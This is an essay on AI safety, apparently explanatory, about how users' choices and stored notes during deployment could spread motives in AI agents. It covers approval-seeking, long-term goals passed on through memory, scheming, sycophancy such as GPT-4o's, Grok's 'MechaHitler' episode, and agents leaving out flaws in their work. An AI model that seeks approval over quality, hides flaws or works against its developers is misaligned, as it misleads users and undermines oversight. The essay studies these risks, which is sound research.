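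One commenter on the post thought it left out reflection, in which a capable model examines and revises its own aims. Another rejected the argument that schemers are likely because many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, saying that the number of possible goals doesn't show which ones a neural network tends to learn. A third pointed out that companies also shape motives directly, by training models on written descriptions of the character they want, and considered this the most promising approach. The reply was that such training can be treated as another selection mechanism. If so, it would often work against the motives that users' approval favours.

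### Change after release

The basic model covers selection before a company releases an AI, but most user selection happens afterwards. One commenter asked what happens if a model keeps learning in use, and another replied that the same analysis works if one specifies which point in time it applies to. In a clarification published in May 2026, Mallen said that AIs' motives are likely to evolve during deployment, especially as AIs gain better memory, communication between instances and continual learning. In his view, culture shapes human motives a great deal, as biological evolution does, and it may come to shape AI motives too.

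*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread*, an earlier post by Mallen, explains why stored text might favour long-term goals. Most dispositions don't cause themselves to be recorded, but a goal that depends on what future runs do gives the present run a reason to influence them, for instance by leaving a note. In this report's terms, such a goal can cause its own reproduction, while a habit of writing long answers reproduces only if something else causes a new record. The post describes the risk as speculative and says that nobody had yet seen a clear example.

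By May 2026 the assessment was firmer. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls long-term goals "sticky" and considers spread during deployment the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developers. It considers such an AI still quite unlikely to arise this way from current models, which are too unreliable and plan too poorly. Its real-world example is the period when xAI's Grok chatbot often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X, where its own posts could reach later runs. A character trait spread in that case, and Grok may never have been pursuing any outcome.

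Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a possible path from approval-seeking to something more ambitious. One run might adopt a long-term goal during a large task and pass it on through memory or shared context, and that goal might then displace approval-seeking. Users' choices would play only a small part. They would have favoured the initial approval-seeking and kept the agent in use, but the new goal's spread would depend on what the agent wrote.

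### Objections and replies

Users rarely select the same way twice, and selection in changing directions adds up to much less than steady selection. One person's choices also serve many purposes. Someone may keep one run on Monday because it was fast and another on Tuesday because it was thorough.

But most people prefer an agent that is pleasant and says the job is done, and a company that trains on millions of choices will reinforce what those choices have in common. This may have caused the sycophancy in GPT-4o. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that one user's choices can build a particular goal, but weaker against the claim that many users' choices can strengthen a general pursuit of approval.

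Users also see results and not motives, which limits what they can pass on through text. A rule to run the tests describes an action, and the model that reads it supplies its own reason for complying, even if the original run was seeking approval. A note can come close to stating a motive, though, if it records that customers who receive refunds give high ratings. Unlike text, retraining can strengthen whatever computations led to the favoured behaviour.

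Under the behavioral selection model, users who can't see an agent's motives can't select against bad ones either. This is correct, but it only shows that an unwanted motive could survive. For users' choices to make the motive more common, it must also lead to better-looking results in some cases, as it does when the work that wins approval isn't the best work. Those cases are common enough to take seriously, since agents often don't mention flaws in their work that users can't easily notice.

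Another objection draws on Mallen's own clarification that current AIs tend to lose coherence in very long contexts, where errors often accumulate instead of correcting themselves. A goal needs more accurate copying than a habit does. A garbled note may still make answers longer, but an agent can't pursue an outcome over months if its description of that outcome changes every week. In the recursion, poor copying means a low b. Mallen expects cultural processes to become important once AIs are coherent and stable enough to sustain them, so this objection should weaken as models improve.

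A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread* argued that selection among text memories is weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. The commenter reasoned that if training hasn't produced a power-seeking model, stored notes are very unlikely to do so, because the same trained model reads every note. The commenter also doubted that any text could be found that would turn current models into schemers, even with much more searching than happens in ordinary use, and thought sloppy work and reward hacking were more likely to spread, since models already show some tendency towards both.

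Mallen agreed that good training lowers the risk, but thought that deployment differs importantly from training because its projects continue. Work done in training usually disappears when the exercise ends, while later runs in deployment can help or undo a project, so it becomes natural for an agent to reason about them. An ambitious task could therefore lead to an ambitious goal without a long search through possible notes. Continual learning would also change the model's weights, and the objection depends on the model that reads the notes staying the same.

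The commenter accepted that thinking about long-term consequences is more natural in deployment, but still expected text memories to be more benign than changes to the weights. Most of the evidence on ordinary memory fits that view. Notes have made agents hastier, less cautious and more eager to please, but models already have these tendencies to some degree. This evidence is weaker for continual learning, where the model reading the notes would change along with them.
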